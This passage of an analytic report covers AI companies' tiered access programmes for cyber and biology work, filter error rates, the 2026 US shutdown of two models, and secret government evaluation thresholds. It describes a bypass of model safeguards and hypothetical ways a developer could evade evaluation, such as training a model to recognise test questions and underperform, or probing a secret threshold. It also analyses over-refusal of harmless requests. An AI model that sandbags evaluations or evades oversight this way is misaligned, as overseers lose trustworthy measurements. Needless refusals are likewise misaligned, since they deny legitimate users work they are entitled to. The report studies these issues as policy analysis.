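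| Who decides | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, in collaboration with the US government |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Data kept | 30 days by default for Mythos, with some exemptions | Same | Same |
| After a refusal | New application after seven days; no separate appeal described | Same | Same |

Applicants need much more proof after the first tier. An individual applying for Defense Access needs a paid plan, a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie. For Red Team Access, a testing firm can show a recent public credit for finding a flaw, or accreditation from a recognised body. A firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. These rules make it harder for both impostors and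 talented new firms to get in.

Anthropic can turn down an organisation that meets the technical requirements. It considers whether someone could force the organisation to share its access, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic doesn't say how much each factor counts, so applicants can't work out their chances.

Members may use the programme only on their own systems or for independent research into flaws. A security firm that wants to use it for clients needs separate approval for each service.

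### OpenAI's Blue and Red tiers

OpenAI gave individuals access earlier. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Tarre's *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* (2026) reported that OpenAI widened the programme in April from a limited group to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Its most trusted members could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, as a limited preview in May, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

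Since August, the programme has had two tiers called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. The table draws on OpenAI's overview and its troubleshooting page.

| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| What it unlocks | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some general models | Specialised security models, and fewer refusals on the newest general models |
| Who may apply | Adults, companies and governments | Businesses and other organisations, with rare individual exceptions |
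| What they must prove | Identity and type of work; individuals also need a physical security key | The same kinds of information, with stronger verification and access controls |
| Who decides | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Target for a decision | Not stated | Not stated |
| Data kept | OpenAI monitors use; retention period not stated | Same |
| After a refusal | Individuals may get another attempt, but Support can't override the result | Not stated |

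An organisation's answers on the application form become part of its contract with OpenAI. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the checks won't prevent all misuse.

Red members need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, the newest of the specialised models, which creates a further grade within Red. Blue members get fewer refusals than the public on GPT-6 Sol but face the same safeguards as everyone else on GPT-6.2 Astra, a stronger general model, according to a newer copy of OpenAI's overview. They must therefore choose between a newer model with ordinary restrictions and an older one with fewer.

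OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives some figures for how much the tiers change. OpenAI sent its models requests for advanced work, such as combining several exploits or getting past a login, and counted how many they completed:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
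| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue access removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model itself still refuses most of these requests. The test provides little evidence of how much Blue helps with everyday defence, since it contains only advanced requests. A higher completion rate also isn't always good. In one of OpenAI's examples, the user wants a tool that bypasses a Mac's password prompts and decrypts the browser's cookies, which would be useful to thieves as well as testers.

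GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses far less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, the ordinary model, but Sol did better on two of the four capability tests that OpenAI described. Defenders without Red access therefore seem to be limited more by permission than by the model's capability.

### Separate programmes for biology

Access to a cybersecurity tier doesn't include access to biology capabilities, just as a Top Secret clearance doesn't give its holder access to every Top Secret document. Anthropic runs a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology filters. Biologists who want Anthropic's strongest models have few alternatives. In August the company admitted that the public version of Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

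OpenAI also has a special access programme for the life sciences. For everyone else, it sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets errors and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model.

A company that builds an app on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of its users, so OpenAI can block one user instead of the whole app. OpenAI says it currently can't unblock an identifier, so a mistaken block can't be undone.

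### What happens to a flagged request

Most flagged cybersecurity requests to Fable 5.2 go to Claude Opus 4.8 instead, and flagged biology requests go to Claude Opus 5. The filters introduced in June also screen for distillation, which means collecting a model's answers on a large scale to train a competing model.

When Fable 5's safeguards divert a request to Opus 4.8, the user usually still gets an answer, but from a weaker model. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that, in a test of AI agents, the pass rate was 22.8 percent on tasks Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6 percent on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8. Differences between the two sets of tasks may explain part of the gap.

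OpenAI may block a flagged request, slow it down or send it to another model, and the model itself may refuse. Any of these can happen to a Daybreak member.

Rerouting a request does less harm than refusing it outright, but it also gives a company less reason to avoid restricting requests by mistake. In the formula for the cautious official, rerouting lowers O, the loss from restricting something needlessly, so the company will restrict even requests that are less likely to be harmful.

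Anthropic promises not to train models on the prompts and answers that it keeps for 30 days. It logs each time an employee looks at them and deletes them on schedule in almost all cases. But a month of a security team's requests may describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet, so the records are worth stealing.

Some customers are exempt from the 30-day rule. Anthropic is also developing a system that runs automatic checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure.

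### How often the filters block harmless requests

When Anthropic released Fable 5, it said the filters were "still stricter than would be ideal". According to SC Media, Valentina Palmiotti, who leads a research team at IBM, complained that the model refused even to read a blog post if the subject was loosely related to security. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, said that asking it to "write secure code" was enough to trigger the filters.

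These complaints are compatible with Anthropic's figure that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. If 4 percent of sessions concerned biology or security and the filters interrupted all of them, the overall rate would be only 4 percent, but biologists and security testers couldn't use the model for their work.

An independent test suggests that the blocks were concentrated in a few subjects. Fable 5 scored 93 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 56 percent when the testers counted refusals as failures, so the safeguards must have blocked roughly two-fifths of the questions. Exam questions aren't typical of what users ask, but few of these were probably dangerous.

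The filters then became stricter in one area and looser in another. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to find some software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks their method more than 99 percent of the time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new filter also flags more harmless requests during routine coding, but doesn't give a number. Several less capable models could find the same flaws, so the extra blocks probably added little security.

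In biology, Anthropic instead loosened its restrictions. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) argues that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. That is a fair defence of the original decision, since most users don't need advanced biology. In August the company rewrote the filter's rules with advice from outside experts and retrained it. In the company's tests, the new filter rerouted about 85 percent fewer biology-related requests.

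The 85 percent drop includes requests that the filter was right to stop, so the error rate may not have fallen by the same amount. A looser filter may also miss more of the dangerous requests. Anthropic checked that the new one would still "generally" catch harmful and dual-use research, which is a weaker assurance than a measured rate. In November, Fable 5.2 was still sending many biology and security requests to weaker models.

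### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Filters have the same problem as the monitor that mostly flagged harmless users. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100 of 1 million requests are harmful, and that a filter catches 99 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest.

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 99 | 9,999 |
| Let through | 1 | 989,901 |

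Fewer than 1 in 100 of the blocked requests are harmful. In general, if p is the share of requests that are harmful, c the share of these that the filter catches and f the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags, the harmful share of blocked requests is:

pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

Catching the last harmful request would hardly change the result, because most of the blocked requests are harmless. For half of them to be harmful, the filter would have to flag only about 1 in 10,000 harmless requests instead of 1 in 100.

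A company can also choose a looser filter that misses more harmful requests. Suppose it catches 90 of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones, or about 1,000. It then lets through 9 more harmful requests and blocks about 9,000 fewer harmless ones. That is an improvement if a harmful request does less than 1,000 times as much damage as a wrong block. The looser filter might well be better for requests to scan a website for weaknesses, but not for requests that could help someone make a biological weapon.

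Verification can reduce wrong blocks without loosening the filter for everyone. If security professionals receive two-thirds of the 9,999 wrong blocks, and they all join a tier that lifts the filter, 6,666 of those blocks disappear. But an attacker who passes verification also escapes the filter, so the company has to rely on monitoring to catch him.

### When verification goes wrong

In the autumn, OpenAI removed access from some individual Daybreak Blue accounts after fixing a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and told the users to reapply, but did not promise to readmit them.

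One of them described this on OpenAI's forum in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*. The user had been approved and had used the tier for more than a month before losing access. After Support confirmed the fault, the user reapplied as instructed and got a message saying that either their identity couldn't be verified or their account was ineligible. One post isn't enough to establish how common this was, but it shows how little a rejected applicant may learn. OpenAI's staff can't override a verification result or explain the checks behind it.

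An earlier version of OpenAI's guidance ruled out retries and appeals. The current version allows another attempt if the system offers one. At Anthropic, someone who lacked evidence the first time can reapply with more a week later, but reapplying doesn't help much if the company misjudged the first application. Neither company's programme page describes an appeal to anyone outside the company.

### Giving defenders the results without the model

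A hospital may need its software flaws fixed without needing a model that can write attacks. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argued that the risk is greatest when users have direct access to the model, because a malicious user can steer it, and much lower when users receive only a particular result, such as a security alert or a patch.

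Anthropic therefore began running Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests repairs, and working with security companies to build the model into their tools. OpenAI describes a similar arrangement in which approved partners do the work and the customer never gets direct access to the model.

This reaches many more defenders than vetting each of them would. It suits repairs better than attack testing, where the tester has to keep changing approach. It is less safe for open-source software, because an attacker can copy the code, have it scanned, and use the reported flaws as a starting point. Anthropic and its partners try to limit this abuse with their own checks.

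### The complaint about gatekeepers

These programmes let two companies decide which defenders get the best tools. In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security firm with access may find flaws and build products that its competitors can't. The AI companies also have a commercial interest in these decisions because they sell access to the models, and Anthropic's Claude Security may compete with products from firms that apply to its programme.

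Anthropic says it wants to get these capabilities to defenders as widely as it responsibly can. In April it suggested that an independent body, bringing together companies and governments, might eventually be the best home for large projects of this kind. OpenAI argues in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that access should be broad but should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". It also argues that attackers will soon have similar capabilities, so withholding them from defenders is also risky. It says buying its services doesn't by itself guarantee a place in Daybreak.

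The wider admission since June has answered much of the complaint as it applies to defensive work. An independent researcher with a passport and a paid plan can now apply for Mythos. But many defenders were still being refused often in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), and Daybreak isn't available in every region.

The complaint remains stronger for attack testing, where individuals generally can't apply and Anthropic caps the number of users. Both companies publish their main requirements, which makes favouritism harder than it was when Anthropic picked its partners one by one. But Anthropic alone judges whether a member has broken its policies and should lose access. A firm that loses access or never gets it would find it hard to prove that the decision was unfair.

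## The US government's AI restrictions of 2026

In June 2026 the US government overruled Anthropic's choice of who could use its newest models. President Trump signed an order on June 2 that set up a voluntary review of powerful AI models. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide. Officials finished the rules for the voluntary review in August but did not make them public.

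### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Much of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is about defending computer systems. Section 3, which covers access to AI models, gave agencies 60 days to set up two things.

Section 3(a) requires a classified benchmarking process, meaning secret tests of a model's cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting the head of CISA and several White House and Pentagon officials. Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was excellent at designing biological viruses but poor at hacking wouldn't reach the threshold.

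Section 3(b) requires a voluntary framework through which a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose the partners who get early access.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so the public may have to wait longer.

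Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. Just Security pointed out that the administration couldn't lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute. But section 3(c) limits only section 3, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

### The directive of June 12 and its reversal

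Anthropic had released both models on June 9.

- June 12: At 5:21 pm in Washington, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that it was disabling both models for all customers. The company had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit by a non-profit group.
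- June 26: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", as Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, reported. Fable 5 stayed off.
- June 30: The department lifted the licence requirement for both models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.
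- July 1: Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide, 19 days after shutting it down. It was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for many of its partners.

Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick also said the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. The second condition is so broad that it hardly limits the department.

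Anthropic also promised the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for government research.

### Why a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. To obey such a rule, a company has to know the nationality of every user.

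The Pentagon can enforce a NOFORN marking on its Secret network because it has vetted everyone with an account. Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users and no reliable way to check their nationality in real time. The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic suspended everyone.

Location is a poor substitute for nationality. A French engineer living in Chicago has an American address, bank card and internet connection, while an American on holiday in Paris may appear to be French. Even if Anthropic had guessed each user's nationality with 99 percent accuracy, 100,000 of every 10 million foreign users would still have had access.

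Companies may now start to collect users' nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to check it. A company with such controls could obey a similar order without cutting off Americans. But everyone would have to prove their nationality to use a chatbot, and the government might issue such orders more readily if they no longer inconvenienced American voters.

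### Whether the flaw justified the shutdown

The government feared that people could bypass the models' safeguards, as Amazon's researchers had done with Fable 5. Anthropic complained that the directive gave no specific details and that officials had described the evidence only verbally.

Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow. It essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, which defenders do every day. Fable 5 had produced one working demonstration of an attack. In later tests, all eight other models that Anthropic tried could write it too, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. The company also warned that recalling models over flaws like this would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to everyone.

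Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal to lose. But others can easily check its claim, because several of the eight models were on public sale. The government hasn't published anything that contradicts it. According to Anthropic, testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that Fable 5's old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

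The government's case was stronger on June 12 than a week later. Amazon's researchers had found a way past the filters within days of the launch, and nobody could be sure it was the only one. The argument from irreversibility also applied, because a successful attack on a bank or power grid may do permanent damage. These risks could justify a few days' shutdown while engineers found out what the technique unlocked. Once they knew it unlocked only what other models already offered, keeping Fable 5 off the market protected very little.

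The case for shutting down Mythos 5 is also weak. Its users were vetted partners who already had the model without the cybersecurity filters, so a way to bypass those filters gave them nothing new.

The two sides had no agreed standard for how serious a bypass must be before a government acts. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a bypass on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's technique would presumably score low on added capability. A company whose product has just been withdrawn has an obvious interest in how the scale is set, but a rough public scale would be better than none.

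### The legal grounds and the word "voluntary"

The Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department also cited a regulation that lets its export office tell a company that particular exports need a licence.

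According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export office, said this kind of letter doesn't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. Skipping that step makes the letter quick, which is useful in an emergency, but it also leaves fewer people to catch a mistake.

An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argued that export law fits AI models badly. An answer from a model clearly reaches the user, so it might count as released technology. But the letter required a licence for the models themselves, which stay on the company's computers, and the export office itself holds that potential access isn't a release. The department lifted the controls in less than three weeks, so the courts had little time to test the argument.

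The episode changed how other developers saw the voluntary review. On June 26, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. It got approval for a broad launch on July 8, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress. The think tank called the system voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion.

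They are probably right about the pressure. A 30-day review is longer than Fable 5's 19-day absence, but a company can plan its launch around a review. A sudden recall disrupts every customer who has started to rely on the model, and nobody knows how long it will last. Still, the June events didn't show that cooperation keeps a company safe. Anthropic received the directive even though it had let the US government test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

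### What is known of the August framework

An official said on August 3 that the framework was complete but wouldn't describe its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4, officials went through the finished version with invited companies.

Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported some of the framework's contents, citing people briefed on those meetings. A covered model is closed (not released for others to download) and has state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art capabilities" or "national security risks". During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it. Officials asked companies to submit models nearly ready for release.

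This definition seems broader than the order's, which depends only on cyber capabilities, but it leaves out open models. Closed models are easier to review because the government knows whom to ask and the developer can still change who gets access. Nobody can recall the copies of an open model once it is released, so a check before release is more valuable for an open model than for an equally capable closed one. Officials told companies that they might include open models later, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026).

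Some of the companies at the meetings complained that they had received little guidance, and those that weren't invited knew even less. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) asked which models the framework covers, who has seen it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

### The lawsuit and the withheld records

On August 7, Protect Democracy asked four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework's text, the legal authority for it, the names of the trusted partners and the terms of GOLD EAGLE, a new clearinghouse through which companies and agencies share information about software flaws. It didn't ask for the classified tests or threshold. It sued on September 1. More than two dozen groups from the left and right also urged the White House to publish the framework, according to *Left-right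 coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

The government produced 132 pages in September but blacked out nearly everything of interest (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On October 30 it refused to release any of the 30 further records it had found, despite its September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

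The government did have to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) went through the list:

| Record | Pages | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, internal deliberation |
| Draft executive order, dated May 24 | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
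| 28 messages to AI companies naming approved partners | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, confidential business information |

The messages run from June 25 to September 17, so officials were approving partners about five weeks before they finished the framework. Officials chose the partners from customer lists that companies had submitted, which suggests that the companies proposed names and the government approved them.

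The national security exemption applies only to information that the government has properly classified. But in August an official had defended the secrecy to Axios by saying the government didn't have to "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was "unclassified". The government may have classified the framework after that, or the official may have overlooked some classified passages. The 2009 order on classification lets an agency classify a document after a member of the public has asked for it, but only if a senior official is personally involved. If only a few passages are classified, the agency should normally release the rest, but the government claimed it couldn't separate any.

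Officials also wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This wording matches none of the three damage tests in the 2009 order, so a reader can't tell which classification level officials had in mind. It may be careless drafting.

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by November 6. In early December there was still no sign of a ruling or a published framework.

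### The case for a secret threshold

If the government published its tests, a developer could tune a model to them. It could remove one skill that the tests measure and leave similar skills untouched, as Nvidia slowed one feature of its chips to comply with the export limit. It could also train the model to recognise the test questions and answer them badly. Even an honest developer might accidentally include published questions in its training data, which would make the scores unreliable.

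Foreign governments could also learn from the tests, because a list of the attacks the NSA worries about would reveal which attacks it thinks AI can carry out, and perhaps which American systems it considers weak.

These are good reasons to hide the test questions, but weaker reasons to hide the threshold. Knowing the threshold doesn't help a foreign spy much if he has never seen the test. It is most useful to a developer that knows its own scores, and the government may share those scores with developers.

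A large developer could also work out a secret threshold by trial and error. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100, and the developer gets a score and a yes or no for each model version it submits. Each well-chosen version halves the remaining range, so the developer needs only seven answers to find the threshold to within one point. Secrecy would therefore be least effective against the companies most able to exploit the threshold, unless the NSA withheld scores or refused repeated requests. Either limit would make it harder for honest developers to plan their releases.

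Officials have defended hiding the framework itself by citing national security and saying the framework is still evolving. The second reason isn't convincing, since agencies often publish rules and amend them later. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works".

### The case against it

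Nobody outside the government can tell whether the tests measure real danger. Any test also has random error. Suppose the threshold is 50, a model's true score is 48, and the error has a standard deviation of 4 points. The model would score above the threshold about 31 percent of the time, and its developer might face a month's delay because of random error. If outsiders could study the tests, they might notice that the error was too large.

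A developer also has no known way to contest the result. Executive Order 14409 sets up nothing like the interagency panel that hears challenges to classification, and it creates no rights enforceable in court. The unpublished framework may include a way to do so.

Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to rule out. The Center for American Progress, where Conner works, described a hypothetical administration that secretly gives one political party early access to a model before an election and denies it to the other. There is no evidence that this has happened. But the Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic when the Commerce Department issued its directive, so outsiders have some reason to want proof that officials treat companies alike.

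The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposed using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres don't depend on AI companies for money, and they have secure facilities where they could check the tests without publishing them. The paper also recommended that the government publish criteria for trusted partners. Outside assessment would add time and cost, and the public would still have to trust the assessors, but it would fix much of the problem.

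CAISI tests models before release and publishes information about their capabilities, which might make it a natural choice. But the White House restricted its role in June, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

### What the European Union publishes

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets out publicly who may evaluate a model and on what grounds. These powers cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate models below that threshold as having systemic risk. Its enforcement powers were due to begin on August 2, 2026, a day after the deadline for the American framework.

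| | US framework | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive order, with no statute named | Published law |
| Threshold | Classified, based on cyber capabilities | Public, based mainly on computing power |
| Open models | Reportedly excluded | Included if they pose systemic risk |
| Access for evaluators | Voluntary, before release | Compulsory on request, with fines for refusal |
| Reasons given to the developer | No published requirement | The request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons |
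| Ways to contest a decision | None published | Objection, later reassessment, and the EU courts |

A developer that refuses access in Europe risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission can also require it to restrict or withdraw a model. Europe's formal powers are therefore stronger than those in the American framework, but a developer can read them in advance. By contrast, the order Anthropic received on June 12 didn't explain the specific danger.

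Because the European computing threshold is public, a developer could stop training just below it, though the Commission's power to designate other models makes this less useful. Computing power is also only a rough guide to what a model can do. The law doesn't make developers wait for approval before release, so European evaluators may find a danger only after the public has the model. The Commission can keep its test questions confidential while the legal basis for testing and the rules for using the questions stay public.

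American developers may eventually have to satisfy both systems. Conner suspects the US framework might restrict what they can share with foreign governments. If it does, a company could face a European fine for withholding a model that the US government had told it not to share.

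## What the classification record predicts for AI access tiers

Overclassification, slow declassification and leaks by vetted people have lasted for decades because the incentives behind them rarely change. AI access tiers are likely to develop the same faults where the same incentives exist. Some of these incentives are weaker for an AI company because it can withdraw access and see how people use its models, and it can lose sales when it refuses people access.

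### How a hosted model differs from a secret

A government can't recall a secret after a newspaper has printed it, but a company can cut off access to a hosted model, because the model runs on the company's computers and users never hold a copy. That is how Anthropic could cut off every user of two models when it received the June directive. Cutting off access doesn't undo help that a user has already received, such as a working exploit, but it limits the damage from admitting the wrong person. Irreversibility is therefore a weaker reason for caution with hosted models than with documents, except where a single answer could contribute to a catastrophe.

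An AI company can also measure its mistakes by running the same requests through two filters and seeing which one interrupts harmless work less often, while no agency can say how much a new classification guide reduced overclassification.

Refusals also cost an AI company money when they drive customers away, a loss that officials who classify too much don't face. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because its safeguards kept intervening. Perla isn't a neutral source, since his business probably gains when customers spread their work over several models.

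Other developers may match a restricted AI capability within months, whereas a secret can last for decades if nobody else discovers it. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, trailed the best closed models in cybersecurity by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models. Anyone may download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The Decoder reports that the institute sees this gap as time for defenders with access to closed models to prepare. The newest capabilities may take longer to spread. Epoch AI, a research group, found that Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol were far above the earlier trend and that no open-weight model had yet reached their level.

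Stolen weights are an exception, because they are like a leaked secret. A thief can run the model without filters or records, and nobody can cut off his access. Safety training gives little protection. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites researchers who removed this training from one of Meta's open-weight models for less than $200 of computing. The lessons about vetting and need to know therefore apply almost unchanged to the staff and contractors who can reach a company's weights.

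### The official's threshold applied to a company

A cautious official restricts anything whose chance of causing harm is above O/(O + U), where O is how much a needless restriction hurts the official and U is how much a harmful release does. A company loses sales when it restricts access needlessly, so its O is higher and it should restrict less than an official would, until a government threat raises its U.

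Suppose that one in every 1,000 wrong blocks drives away a customer worth $100, so a wrong block costs the company 10 cents on average. Suppose also that a harmful answer costs it $1.90 on average, mostly through damage to its reputation. The threshold is:

0.10/(0.10 + 1.90) = 5%

The government then threatens to shut the model down if its filters miss something dangerous. If each harmful answer has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a shutdown that costs $100 million, U rises by $10. The last column of the table assumes that the chances of harm among borderline requests are spread evenly from 0 to 40 percent, as in the official's case.

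| Situation | O | U | Threshold | Borderline requests restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No government threat | $0.10 | $1.90 | 5% | 87.5% |
| Threat of a shutdown | $0.10 | $11.90 | 0.8% | 97.9% |
| Same threat, but customers leave five times as often | $0.50 | $11.90 | 4% | 89.9% |

The threat makes the company slightly stricter than the official, whose threshold was 1 percent, even though the requests are no more dangerous than before.

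These amounts are invented, but the events of 2026 can test whether restrictions move in the predicted direction. After the June shutdown, Anthropic blocked the technique that had alarmed the government, even though this interrupted harmless coding more often. The technique hadn't become more dangerous, so a rise in U is the most likely explanation.

Anthropic then loosened its restrictions after the government had lifted the export controls and customers had complained. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's September announcement of a new model, said that users of its coding tool should expect about 60 percent fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity filters. Better filters can reduce wrong blocks at any threshold, so this figure alone is weak evidence that Anthropic moved its threshold. But Anthropic also began letting the public use its best model to find software flaws, though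 not to write exploits for them. That change did move the threshold, as the formula predicts when O rises or U falls.

The June launch fits the formula less well. Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests before any directive, at an obvious commercial cost, because it thought misuse could be catastrophic. A company can care about harm to others as well as its own losses. It can also fear the government before receiving an explicit threat, and Anthropic had been working with officials for weeks. Either concern would have made U high from the start. The formula therefore predicts how a company will change its restrictions better than it predicts how strict they will be at first.

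### Over-restriction will last longest in small fields

Filters will probably improve quickly for common requests and slowly for specialists' requests. Many paying customers notice when a filter blocks questions about blood tests, but the company loses few sales when it blocks toxicologists. In that case, the company's position is closer to that of an official classifying information, who loses little by restricting too much.

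The first changes to Fable 5 followed this pattern. In August, Anthropic made it easier to ask about symptoms, lab results and school biology, but still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that harmless requests had stopped some sessions mid-task before the change.

OpenAI has a similar problem in security. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, the company admits that its filters can "also block legitimate defensive work".

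This is only moderate evidence for the incentive explanation, because toxicology questions are also more dangerous than questions about blood tests. A fairer test would be to send each company the same harmless requests from several fields every six months. If mistaken blocks fell as fast for toxicologists as for the general public, the prediction would be wrong.

### Restrictions will fall slowly where the government must agree

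Secrets stay classified for decades partly because officials gain nothing by releasing them. An AI company has to reconsider its restrictions more often, since each new model needs its own filters and a rival may already offer what the company is withholding.

A simple prediction that AI restrictions will last for years has done badly so far. Anthropic opened the search for software flaws to the public 12 weeks after launching Fable 5. The blogger thezvi noted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic dropped its hidden limits on AI development work within 48 hours. Anthropic estimated that those limits would have affected about 0.03 percent of traffic, so even a small group of users can force a quick change if it complains loudly enough.

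Decisions that need the government's agreement are more likely to be slow. A restriction on access stays in place if either the company or the government objects to lifting it, just as an old record that contains several agencies' secrets stays classified if one of them objects to its release. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, only US organisations could use it, and the company was still coordinating with the government on letting in others. The government also helps to review applications for Anthropic's highest cybersecurity tier, which have no target date for a decision.

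The arrival of comparable open-weight models will test this prediction. If AISI's gap held for Mythos Preview, which came out in April, an open-weight model would match it between August and November 2026, though Mythos Preview's unusually large lead could delay this. Once an open-weight model matches it, restricting the same capability protects much less. The prediction fails if companies and the government lift their joint restrictions as soon after that point as companies lift restrictions they set alone.

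### Proving trustworthiness will cost small firms more per person

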